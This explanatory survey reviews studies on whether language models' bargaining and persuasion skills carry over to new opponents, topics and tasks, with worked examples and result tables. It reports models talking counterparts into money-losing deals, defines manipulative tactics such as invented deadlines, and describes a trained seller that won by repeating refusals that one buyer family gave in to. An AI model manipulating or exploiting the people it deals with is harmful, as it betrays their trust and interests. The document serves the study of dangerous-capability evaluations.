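# Does negotiation and persuasion skill in language models generalize across domains?

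## What does it mean for negotiation or persuasion skill to generalize?

Negotiation or persuasion skill generalizes when it carries over from the setting in which a model was trained or tested to a different one. Language models now bargain over prices, arrange meetings for their users and argue for political positions. Researchers measure how well they do so in a handful of settings, such as the sale of a second-hand bicycle or a ten-minute chat with a paid participant about a tax. How far the skill carries over depends on what counts as skill, how researchers score it, and how the settings differ.

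### Negotiation, persuasion and manipulation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of bargaining tests adapted from business-school courses, defines negotiation as an interactive search for an agreement that every party prefers to walking away. A deal is worth making only if it beats each party's best alternative, such as another job offer or another buyer. A negotiator can create value by finding terms that make the agreement worth more to both sides together, and can claim value by taking a larger share of that total. For example, if a job candidate cares most about the city and a recruiter cares most about the starting date, each can concede the point the other cares about most, and both end up better off. When price is the only issue, any gain for one side is a loss for the other, so a negotiator can only claim value.

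Persuasion is an attempt to change what another person or model, the persuadee, believes or does. It can work through reasons and evidence that the persuadee is free to examine. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the persuadee's reasoning, for example with an invented deadline or an appeal to guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. It treats coercion as separate because coercion forcibly removes options.

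Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family fits some ordinary case poorly. People commonly call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body rely more on feeling than on argument, but they are not obviously manipulative. Anyone who wants to count manipulation in transcripts therefore has to choose a list of tactics. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

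They also measured efficacy and propensity, which are easy to confuse. Efficacy is how much the persuadee's beliefs or actions change, and propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. In their data, frequent use of the tactics did not consistently predict success, so a test of propensity cannot replace a test of efficacy.

Negotiation and persuasion overlap, but they are not the same. A buyer who argues that the bicycle's chain is worn out is persuading, and one who invents a rival seller is manipulating. But a bargainer can also gain by making a well-chosen offer, waiting, or leaving the table. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market where models use one command to make binding offers and another to send messages. When five models from 2025 played 15,000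 bargains there, OpenAI's o3 did best as a seller. It opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the others opened at about twice, and then lowered its price faster than they did to close the sale. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, settled soonest, and got the smallest share. These associations concern prices and timing more than eloquence, but they come from only five models and don't prove that the opening price made the difference.

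Negotiation and persuasion are not fully separate, since a high opening price can shift the other side's idea of what is reasonable, an effect psychologists call anchoring. But persuasion can also happen without negotiation. A chatbot that argues for a tax, for example, has nothing to trade and gains nothing by walking away.

### One bargain in numbers

Suppose that a buyer will pay at most 100 for a bicycle and that the seller will accept no less than 60. These limits are the two sides' reservation prices, and each side usually keeps its own secret. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, and the gap of 40 is the surplus. If they settle on 70, the buyer pays 30 less than the limit and the seller receives 10 more than the minimum. The buyer's surplus share is

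(100 − 70) / (100 − 60) = 30 / 40 = 75%,

and the seller has the other 25%. In general, if b is the buyer's reservation price, s the seller's and p the agreed price, the buyer captures (b − p) / (b − s) and the seller (p − s) / (b − s).

The formula covers only deals that close, so a high share alone doesn't make a good bargainer. A buyer who takes 75% of the surplus but closes half of all bargains earns 15 per attempt, while one who takes 50% and closes nine in ten earns 18. Bergemann and colleagues therefore rank models by surplus share multiplied by the rate of agreement. Some bargains should fail. If the seller's limit were 105, no price would suit both sides, and any agreement would leave at least one of them worse off than without a deal.

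The same deal can get different scores on different bargaining tests, because researchers score it against different prices. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model on six bargaining and scheduling tasks, two of which are about price. In Marketplace, they score the buyer between the two reservation prices, as above. In the other, built from Craigslist advertisements, they score the buyer between the advertised price and the buyer's target price. If the bicycle is advertised at 120 and the buyer's target is 80, a deal at 90 earns the buyer 75% on the Craigslist scale but 25% on the Marketplace scale.

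### Scoring persuasion

Persuasion doesn't end in a price that researchers can record, so they ask people what they think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked with language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of opinion from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for two to ten turns. The effect is the average final rating among people the model tried to persuade, minus the average final rating in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

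Suppose both groups start at 48, and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 50. The persuaded group moved 10 points, but 2 of those would have come anyway, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time they see a question, so the model's effect is 8 points. Real effects in these experiments were about this large. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. An average of 8 could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people changed sides.

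The comparison group matters as much as the scale. Akbulut and colleagues gave control participants information cards that already favoured one side, so their result measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The researchers also counted actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, because a person may report a new opinion without acting on it.

Negotiation and persuasion scores depend on the other party as well as the model. A buyer's share of the surplus depends on the seller, and an attitude change depends on who is listening and how firmly they hold their view. So a claim that a model "is persuasive" describes a result with particular people on a particular subject.

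### Four distances

The narrowest form of generalization is to a new opponent in the same game. A model that practises against one seller may learn that this seller always gives way in the fourth round, which is useless against a seller who never does. Researchers test whether the model's skill carries over by using held-out opponents, which it did not face in training.

With a new subject or scenario, the rules stay the same but the content changes. For example, the model might negotiate over flats instead of bicycles, or argue about immigration instead of a tax. The model may know less about the new subject, and the people it talks to may care more about it.

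A new kind of task has different rules, so different tactics work. A bold first offer and slow concessions help when haggling over a price. When two players divide a pile of books, hats and balls that they value differently, it helps to find out what the other player wants. Moving from bargaining to pure persuasion is a bigger change of the same kind, because the model can no longer make offers.

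A new setting changes who the model is talking to and why they are there. Many tests use a second language model to play the listener, and others pay people to take part. Outside experiments, people choose what to talk about and when to stop. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared persuasion in an experimental conversation with persuasion during everyday use. They built an everyday chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved attitudes about ten times as much,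 by 0.36 standard deviations.

Much of that gap has little to do with how well the chatbot argued. In the covert group, 40% of users never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The covert chatbot was also told to mention the subject only in passing, so the comparison mixes a change of setting with a change of method. Tests often change several things at once like this, and when a score falls, the experimenter can't easily tell which change was responsible.

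### Three kinds of evidence

Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. The model trains on the donor task and is then tested on a different one, the recipient task. Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of their small model on each of their six tasks and tested every copy on all six. Training on Craigslist raised the score on Marketplace from 0.17 to 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on a calendar task, in which the model negotiates a meeting time, lowered the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. Transfer can therefore be harmful, and a gain can come merely from practice in making offers in the format that the test requires.

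Measuring correlation across models requires no training. Researchers give the same set of models two tests and calculate the rank correlation between the results, which is 1 if the tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games of bargaining, bluffing and alliance. Model rankings were similar across some families of games but not others, and the model that came last overall came first in three games.

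Researchers can also test a single model in different situations. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Results differed between domains and between countries, and the researchers warn that findings from one region may not hold in another.

A small invented example keeps the three apart. Three models, here named Ash, Birch and Cedar, take a haggling test and two persuasion tests.

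| Model | Surplus share in haggling | Attitude change on a tax | Attitude change on a diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Birch | 50% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Cedar | 60% | 8 points | 3 points |

The three tests rank the models in the same order, so every rank correlation is 1. Suppose someone then trains Ash on haggling until it captures 60% of the surplus, but its effect on opinions about the tax stays at 4 points. The training did not transfer to persuasion, despite the perfect correlation. Cedar may lead on every test only because it is larger and follows instructions better, and haggling practice gives Ash neither advantage.

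Skill can also transfer without a positive correlation between haggling and persuasion scores. If we swapped the tax scores of Ash and Cedar, the best haggler would be the worst persuader, and the rank correlation would be −1. Haggling practice could still add two points to every model's tax score. Skill would then have transferred in all three models, but the order of their persuasion scores would not have changed.

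Cedar's score drops from 8 points on the tax to 3 on the diet. The more likely reason is that people hold firmer views about what they eat, not that Cedar's skill fails to carry over, because the other two models' scores also drop and the ranking of the three stays the same. A score of 8 on both subjects would not have proved transfer, because Cedar's developer might have trained it on each separately. It also would not have shown how Cedar compares with the other models, since Ash might have scored 12 on the diet.

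### Two ways to train a model

Only transfer requires training a model, and most of the experiments use one or both of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that can already converse is trained further on example transcripts and learns to produce similar replies. Bergemann and colleagues took their examples from a stronger model bargaining against itself. The trained model picks up the habits in the transcripts, whether or not those habits helped anyone get a better price.

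In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, such as whether it got a good price, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded high rewards. It can discover tactics that weren't in any transcript, but it can also learn to exploit the particular opponent or scoring rule that supplied the reward.

Imitation often comes before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Before training, Hua and colleagues' small model rarely opened with a low bid on Craigslist, and reinforcement learning alone did not improve it there. They first had it imitate examples of such bids and then rewarded it for results.

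### Why the question matters for safety

Developers and governments use dangerous-capability evaluations to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. These evaluations test whether the model can do something that could cause serious harm. They sample a few scenarios because nobody can test every conversation a model might have. For example, the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues use the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published alongside Gemini 3 Pro.

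Readers of such a document want to know whether the model could manipulate people, but the experiment tests this only for certain topics, prompts and paid volunteers. If the skill generalizes broadly, a low score in one scenario is some reassurance about the others, and a high score is a warning. If it generalizes narrowly, a model could pass the tested scenarios and still be dangerous in an untested one, or look alarming in a paid conversation that few people would choose to have.

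## Do learned tactics work against new opponents?

Tactics that a language model learns against one opponent usually work against another, at least when both opponents are language models and the rules stay the same. In five studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models to bargain or persuade and then tested them against new opponents. All five report that the trained models did well against at least one new opponent, but one model in one study improved only against a model closely related to its training opponents.

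### How much the opponent matters

Even without training, a model's results vary widely with its counterpart. In the market that Bergemann and colleagues built, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item from a Craigslist or Amazon listing. The seller posts a price, and the two alternate for up to ten rounds. On each turn, a model can use up to three commands to make offers, send messages, look up past prices or quit. Because offers are commands, software can record the agreed price without interpreting the conversation. In the tournament of five models, every model played both roles against every other model and against a copy of itself, over the same 600 items. For 200 of these items, no price suited both sides.

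The table gives each model's average surplus share in the deals it closed, across all five opponents.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

These averages hide large differences between opponents. As a buyer, o3 captured 61.8% of the surplus from DeepSeek-V3 but only 32.3% from a copy of itself. When no price suited both sides, o3 still talked GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss in 11.5% of bargains and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, but never a copy of itself. A test against one weak seller would have made o3 look far stronger than a test against a good one. Despite bargaining hard, o3 also closed more deals than any other model, as both buyer and seller.

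### Imitation helped, and reinforcement learning undid it

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3 8B and 14B, which have about 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, in which a model played each bargain eight times and shifted towards what it had done in the attempts that scored above average. After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in training. Both opponents were new to the models in the first test, because the transcripts contained only DeepSeek-R1.

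| Surplus share of the 8B buyer | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Imitation also raised this buyer's rate of agreement to about 70% against each opponent. Its earnings per attempt (its share of the surplus multiplied by its rate of agreement) rose from 12% to 28% of the surplus against GPT-4.1, and from 6% to 25% against o3-mini. So the habits it copied from DeepSeek-R1 worked on two models that played no part in the transcripts. Its share against o3-mini also rose from 1.8% to 31.5% in bargains where its own limit was lowest, which leave little room for error, so it had not just memorised prices.

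Some of this was probably basic competence. Before training, the 8B buyer closed little more than half of the possible deals, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest that imitation may mainly have taught it to bargain coherently. The 14B model, which could already bargain, gained less. As a seller, it learned to hold out, and this habit carried over to new opponents and hurt its results. It closed 97.3% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 before imitation and 49.3% afterwards. The trained sellers took between 51% and 68% of the surplus in the deals they closed, depending on the price band. Even at 68%, the 14B seller would have earned about 34% of the surplus per attempt, less than the 38% it earned before training.

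Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for what happened next. A bargain could earn up to 2.5 points, with up to 1.5 for issuing commands that worked and making offers consistent with earlier ones, and up to 1 for the model's share of the surplus. Walking away scored zero on the surplus part, and so did accepting a deal beyond the model's own limit. For example, if the bicycle seller's minimum was 60, selling at 55 meant a loss but scored the same zero as sensibly refusing, while selling at 62 scored slightly more. A seller that took every offer would therefore never score worse on this part than one that walked away from the same offers.

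Reinforcement learning brought the 14B seller's agreement rate against GPT-4.1 back to 99.0%, and its share fell back to about where it began. The 8B seller began selling at a loss more often when no price suited both sides. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained with, it did so in 6.5% of bargains, up from 0.25% after imitation. The increase was smaller against GPT-4.1, its training opponent, from 0.5% to 4.0%.

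The explanation fits the sellers better than the 8B buyer. That buyer's share was 20.4%, so even if it had closed every deal, it would have earned only about 20% of the surplus per attempt, less than the 28% it earned after imitation. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the buyer's surplus per attempt, which the last part of the reward measures. The points for working commands and consistent offers may have favored behavior that reduced this surplus, or training as the seller may have changed how the model played the buyer, since one network played both roles. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether tactics learned from rewards work on new opponents, because after reinforcement learning the buyer had no gain left even against its training opponent.

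### A buyer that learned from rewards alone

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that flaw from the reward in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their buyer, a 30B version of Qwen3, received its share of the surplus as the reward for a deal and zero for walking away. Any offer above the buyer's limit ended the bargain with a score of −1, so a bad deal was now worse than no deal. The buyer trained without an imitation stage, bargaining over 802 Amazon products against an untrained copy of itself, and software stopped the seller from going below its cost.

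The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases over 60 rounds of updates:

- In rounds 0 to 12 it learned to open low, and its share of the surplus rose.
- In rounds 12 to 20 it opened so low that sellers walked away, and its average reward stalled.
- In rounds 20 to 30 it raised its openings slightly and agreements recovered.
- From round 30 onwards its openings fell again, but this time it still closed about 90% of possible deals, in longer conversations.

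In one example, a bottle of cologne was listed at $70, the buyer could pay up to $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and raised its offer to its $56 limit on the second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought at that price, capturing 79% of the surplus.

Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasive language. They may be right, but the low opening offers and steady agreement could also mean that the buyer had learned how far this particular seller would go. Testing this would require keeping the buyer's offers the same and changing its words, which the study didn't do.

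On 128 held-out products, the trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.766 against the kind of seller it had trained with. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.402 as a buyer against the same kind of seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, which the trained buyer had never faced, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408 and GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell to 0.182. Most of the drop therefore reflects a tougher seller. The trained buyer kept its lead but closed fewer deals, 75% against 91%.

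The study reports 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share captured in closed deals, but both can't be right if a quarter of bargains ended with no deal and no reward. If 0.408 is the share, the trained buyer's average reward is about 0.31 and GPT-5.4's is about 0.17. The trained buyer does better than GPT-5.4 under either interpretation.

About half of the trained buyer's improvement over the untrained model came from no longer offering more than its own limit. Against GPT-5.4, the untrained buyer did this in 32% of bargains and lost one point each time, while the trained buyer never did. Staying within a budget is useful with any opponent, but it is closer to following instructions than to bargaining.

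Liu and colleagues also gave the practice seller new personalities through its prompt. The trained buyer earned 0.695 from a seller told to beg, 0.499 from one told to insult and threaten, and 0.117 from one told to refuse nearly everything. GPT-5.4 earned 0.380, 0.126 and roughly zero from the same sellers. The stubborn seller is the most informative test because it concedes least to a low opening offer, and the trained buyer lost most of its advantage against it.

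### Sellers of four sizes

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, asked whether larger models gain more from this kind of practice. They trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, from 2.3B to 31B, to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, the seller can gain only at the buyer's expense, while on others both sides can gain by trading concessions. The models trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers, and were tested against a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

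Each seller's score ranged from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. Every seller faced the same 1,152 bargains. The researchers repeated the training with triple the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, and tested those sellers after about half as many updates.

| Size | Gain at the standard rate | Gain at the tripled rate | First message names contract terms, before and after (tripled rate) |
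|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.4%, 0.1% |
| 4.5B | 0.023 | 0.089 | 4.4%, 20.7% |
| 12B | 0.063 | 0.076 | 2.4%, 76.6% |
| 31B | 0.078 | 0.080 | 26.0%, 99.7% |

At the standard rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest didn't measurably improve. At the tripled rate, all four improved, the second smallest most, so part of the apparent effect of size came from the training settings. Larger sellers reached higher final scores under both settings, but they had also started higher. These results don't establish a general law about size, because the two larger models also differed from the smaller ones in design and used more computing power in training, and the researchers trained each version only once.

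The change in tactics follows model size more closely. The trained 12B and 31B sellers usually opened by naming about six terms at once, in their own favour. If the buyer had accepted these openings, the sellers would have scored about 0.75, and the deals they reached scored only 0.13 lower. Most of their gain, 75% to 81%, came from terms like price. At the standard rate, buyers lost about nine-tenths of what these sellers gained, so the sellers had mainly learned to claim value. At the tripled rate, buyers lost about half as much as the sellers gained, and the deals became more valuable overall.

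These gains appeared with two buyers that the sellers had not encountered in training, and the 31B seller at the tripled rate did equally well against both. In a separate run, Tabacof and Joglekar trained the 2.3B model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, but the rise came entirely from a gain of 0.112 against GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative of its training buyers. Its score against Claude Sonnet 5 did not improve (−0.012, within the margin of error).

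The transcripts from this run suggest why. More than half of the seller's turns began with "I appreciate", nine in ten contained stray code, and in failed bargains the seller repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. Apparently OpenAI's models gave way to this and Anthropic's didn't. But the run had only one test buyer from each company, so the difference could be specific to those two models. If the researchers had tested only against GPT-5.6 Terra, a new opponent by any ordinary definition, they would have concluded that the tactic generalized.

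### Persuaders and new persuadees

Two persuasion studies changed the opponent, the persuadee, after training. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model to get the persuadee to agree to a request, such as asking a senior doctor to adopt a new hospital protocol. A larger Qwen3 model played the persuadee. Its prompt gave it a secret, a motive and one of four reasons to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. The persuader had to work these out from the conversation.

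Rewarding only the final decision gives little guidance, because it doesn't show which of the persuader's messages helped. The researchers questioned the persuadee after every turn, in a copy of the conversation that they then discarded. They asked whether the persuader understood the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader's approach was effective, and whether the persuadee felt more open than before. For each question, they subtracted the persuadee's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes", then averaged the three results into a belief score. The persuader's reward for each turn was half the change in this score, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.4 earned 0.3. The final decision carried a larger reward, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and a second model added or subtracted up to two points for strategy.

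The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 held-out scenarios, compared with 5.0% before training. Training without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8%. Training with only that reward reached 19.2%, because the persuader left persuadees well disposed but often failed to get a firm yes. The most successful version opened about 80% of conversations by asking what worried the other side, and later moved to detailed plans and requests for commitment.

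Liu, Shen and colleagues then tested the persuaders on 60 of the scenarios, replacing the persuadee with two models they had not used in training. The table shows how often each persuader won full acceptance.

| Persuader | Qwen3-14B (training persuadee) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B model | 52% | 75% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 38% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 23% | 18% |
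| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 12% | 10% |

The trained 4B model beat every larger untrained model with all three persuadees. But the study didn't test the untrained 4B model on the two new persuadees, so it can't show how much of the 75% and 45% came from training. Training very likely contributed a lot, since the model began at 5% with the original persuadee and the larger Qwen3-14B managed only about 10% with the new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna may agree more readily than the training persuadee, so the 75% doesn't mean that the tactics worked better on it. With 60 conversations in each cell, a figure such as 45% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

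The new persuadees were also less new than they seem, because all three models were given the same instructions about when to accept, reject, or end a stalled conversation. A persuader that had learned to satisfy those instructions would do well with any model that followed them. But results still varied by model. When the persuadee's position was tied to its sense of identity, the trained model won over GPT-5.6 Luna in 80% of conversations and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%.

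Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, started from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender persuades by choosing what information to reveal, and the receiver knows this and updates its beliefs correctly. Suppose a receiver thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true and will endorse it at 50% or more. A sender who always reveals the truth wins an endorsement 30% of the time. If the sender instead commits to giving a favourable report whenever the claim is true, and also in three out of seven cases when it is false, favourable reports arrive 60% of the time and half of them are correct. The receiver knows this rule and still endorses the claim after every favourable report, so the sender wins endorsements twice as often.

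Cheng and You turned collections of human debates into such games and used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model from Meta as the sender, against a fixed receiver model. The sender's reward was its payoff from the receiver's final position minus the payoff it could expect from the receiver's initial beliefs. They report that the small model became about as persuasive as much larger models, and that the improvement carried over to receivers with different architectures. The theory gives a reason to expect this, because what a sender should reveal depends on the receiver's beliefs and goals, and any receiver that updates sensibly should respond in a similar way. But the receivers were language models, which only approximate such reasoning, so the sender could also have learned what sways language models in particular.

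### What success against a new opponent proves

When only the opponent changes, the model still issues the same commands, pursues the same goal and has the same number of turns as in practice. The 30B buyer's improvement at staying within its budget would help it against any seller in that game. Such gains are real, but they would look the same whether the model had learned to bargain or only to play one game well. Only a test in a game with different rules could show which it had learned.

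The opponents may also share weaknesses. Developers train their models on overlapping text and then train them further to be helpful. Bergemann and colleagues suspect that this leaves general-purpose models too agreeable to bargain well. Tabacof and Joglekar cite earlier findings that model buyers favour the first proposal they receive and that deals between models stay close to the opening offer. If most models have these habits, a bold opening will beat nearly all of them, including those from companies whose models the bargainer has never faced. Consistent with this, the 31B seller almost always opened with a long list of terms in its own favour, and it gained equally against OpenAI's and Anthropic's buyers. Its success could reflect negotiating skill or a single tactic that works on every current model.

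Adding a test buyer from a second company showed that the 2.3B seller's trick worked on only one of the two buyers, but it can't reveal a trick that works on both. A simple check, which Tabacof and Joglekar note they didn't run, would be a scripted seller that makes one ambitious offer and repeats it until the buyer accepts. If it scored nearly as well as the trained models, their tactics would amount to little more than a bold opening offer. Against other AI agents, exploiting a weakness they all share is as profitable as real skill. But people may not share that weakness, and none of the five studies had its trained model bargain with people or try to persuade them.

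## Does training on one kind of task improve another?

Training a language model on one kind of bargaining improves its performance on another mainly when the two have similar rules, and can worsen it when they don't. The fullest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, who used a method they call SocialRL to train each copy of a small model on one of six tasks, and tested it on the other five. The two largest gains were between two games about price. Other researchers trained models on board games, card games or insurance sales, and tested them on mathematics, new games and travel negotiation. Those models also improved, but some of the improvement probably came from following instructions better.

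### Six tasks on one scale

The starting model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions. In each task, it represented one side and faced another language model with its own private goals.

- **Deal or No Deal:** two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player privately values the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each.
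- **CaSiNo:** two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5 points if it is the camper's first priority, 4 if it is the second and 3 if it is the third.
- **Job Interview:** a worker and a recruiter agree on salary, weekly holiday, position, workplace and company. There are about 10,000 possible contracts, and the two sides usually care about different terms.
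- **Craigslist:** a buyer and a seller haggle over an advertised item.
- **Marketplace:** the model buys from a seller whose first price is bad for the buyer, but some price always suits both.
- **Calendar:** the model arranges a meeting for its user with someone who prefers the times the user likes least.

Each attempt received one reward between 0 and 1 at the end. In the two price games, the reward was the model's share of the range between two prices. In Calendar, booking the user's favourite time among those free on both calendars scored 1, and booking the least favourite scored 0. For example, if the free times are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the user, a meeting at the time worth 0.5 scores (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5.

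The other three tasks needed an adjustment, because 60% of the available points is a good result when both sides want the same things and a poor one when they don't. For each scenario, Hua and colleagues calculated a reference result, m. In the two division games, m is the most a player could get from an efficient split in which neither player would rather have the other's pile. In Job Interview, m is what the player would get from the contract that leaves the worse-off side as well off as possible. If z is the fraction of the points that the player actually won, the reward is

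r = [σ((z − m) / 0.2) − σ(−m / 0.2)] / [σ((1 − m) / 0.2) − σ(−m / 0.2)],

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is steepest at m. A player who wins 60% of the points earns 0.64 if the reference is 0.5, but only 0.44 if the reference is 0.7.

### How to read the results

The table gives the scores of all six trained copies, with each copy's score on its own training task in bold.

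| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Average change on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | |
| Deal or No Deal | **0.656** | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | **0.503** | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | **0.583** | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 | +0.050 |
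| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | **0.594** | 0.373 | 0.161 | +0.026 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | **0.540** | 0.172 | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | **0.838** | +0.001 |

Each row is the task a model was trained on, and each column is the task it was tested on. The effect of training is the difference between a score and the score at the top of its column. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. No other gain on a task the model wasn't trained on exceeds 0.072.

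The averages in the last column can mislead. Craigslist has the highest, which is

(−0.019 + 0.018 − 0.032 − 0.035 + 0.317) / 5 = +0.050.

All of this comes from Marketplace, and the average change over the other four tasks is about −0.017. Marketplace training made the model better at haggling but, on average, slightly worse at other kinds of task. Its average change outside Marketplace is +0.001, but that includes Craigslist, which also involves haggling. Without Craigslist the average is about −0.045, mainly because the Job Interview score dropped from 0.479 to 0.371.

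Job Interview training had smaller but more widespread benefits. It raised four of the other five scores, by between 0.010 and 0.072, and lowered the Marketplace score by 0.013. Excluding the largest gain, on Calendar, the average change was still about +0.015. Negotiating a five-term contract gives a model practice in keeping the terms that matter most and conceding the rest, which could also help it divide a pile of objects or choose between meeting times.

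A gain of 0.03 also means more on some tasks than on others. Training on CaSiNo raised the CaSiNo score by only 0.027, while training on Marketplace raised the Marketplace score by 0.664. Craigslist training produced 48% of the gain that direct training did on Marketplace, and Marketplace training produced 69% on Craigslist. Job Interview training produced 37% on Deal or No Deal and 30% on Calendar. On CaSiNo, Job Interview training led to a slightly higher score than CaSiNo training did (0.511 against 0.503).

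Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. In a separate set of tests, the untrained model scored 0.454 on CaSiNo instead of 0.476, a gap about as large as many of the changes in the table. The large gains between the price games and the two large losses from Calendar training are much larger than this gap. Hua and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeating the tests but not the training, so a second copy of the model trained on the same task might have transferred differently.

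Those losses were on Craigslist and Job Interview. Calendar training taught the model to turn down convenient but unattractive times. It scheduled 74% of meetings and got the user's best time in 38% of attempts. The comparison copy, trained on Marketplace, scheduled 92% but got the best time in only 16%. A model that has learned to refuse might lose deals on other tasks, but this is only a guess, because Hua and colleagues don't report how often the Calendar copy reached agreement on them.

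### Why the price games help each other

The copies trained on the two price games picked up similar habits. The untrained Craigslist buyer usually opened at its own target price and went below it in only 3% of bargains, while the trained buyer opened below its target in 78%. In one bargain, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model offered $209 and ended up paying $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and bought at $190.

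After training, the buyer's average opening offer in Marketplace fell from 96% of its limit to 36%. The untrained buyer also revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, while the trained buyer almost never did. Opening low and keeping the limit secret are useful in both games, so a model that learns these habits in one should do better in the other.

The model learned to make low opening bids largely from the example bargains it imitated before reinforcement learning. The researchers kept a copy of the model from that stage as the starting point for later experiments. If the finished Craigslist copy went through the same stage, the earlier copy's scores suggest when the transfer happened.

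| Task | Untrained | After imitating Craigslist bargains | After reinforcement learning on Craigslist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.397 | 0.583 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.444 | 0.491 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.586 | 0.564 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.447 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.375 | 0.266 |

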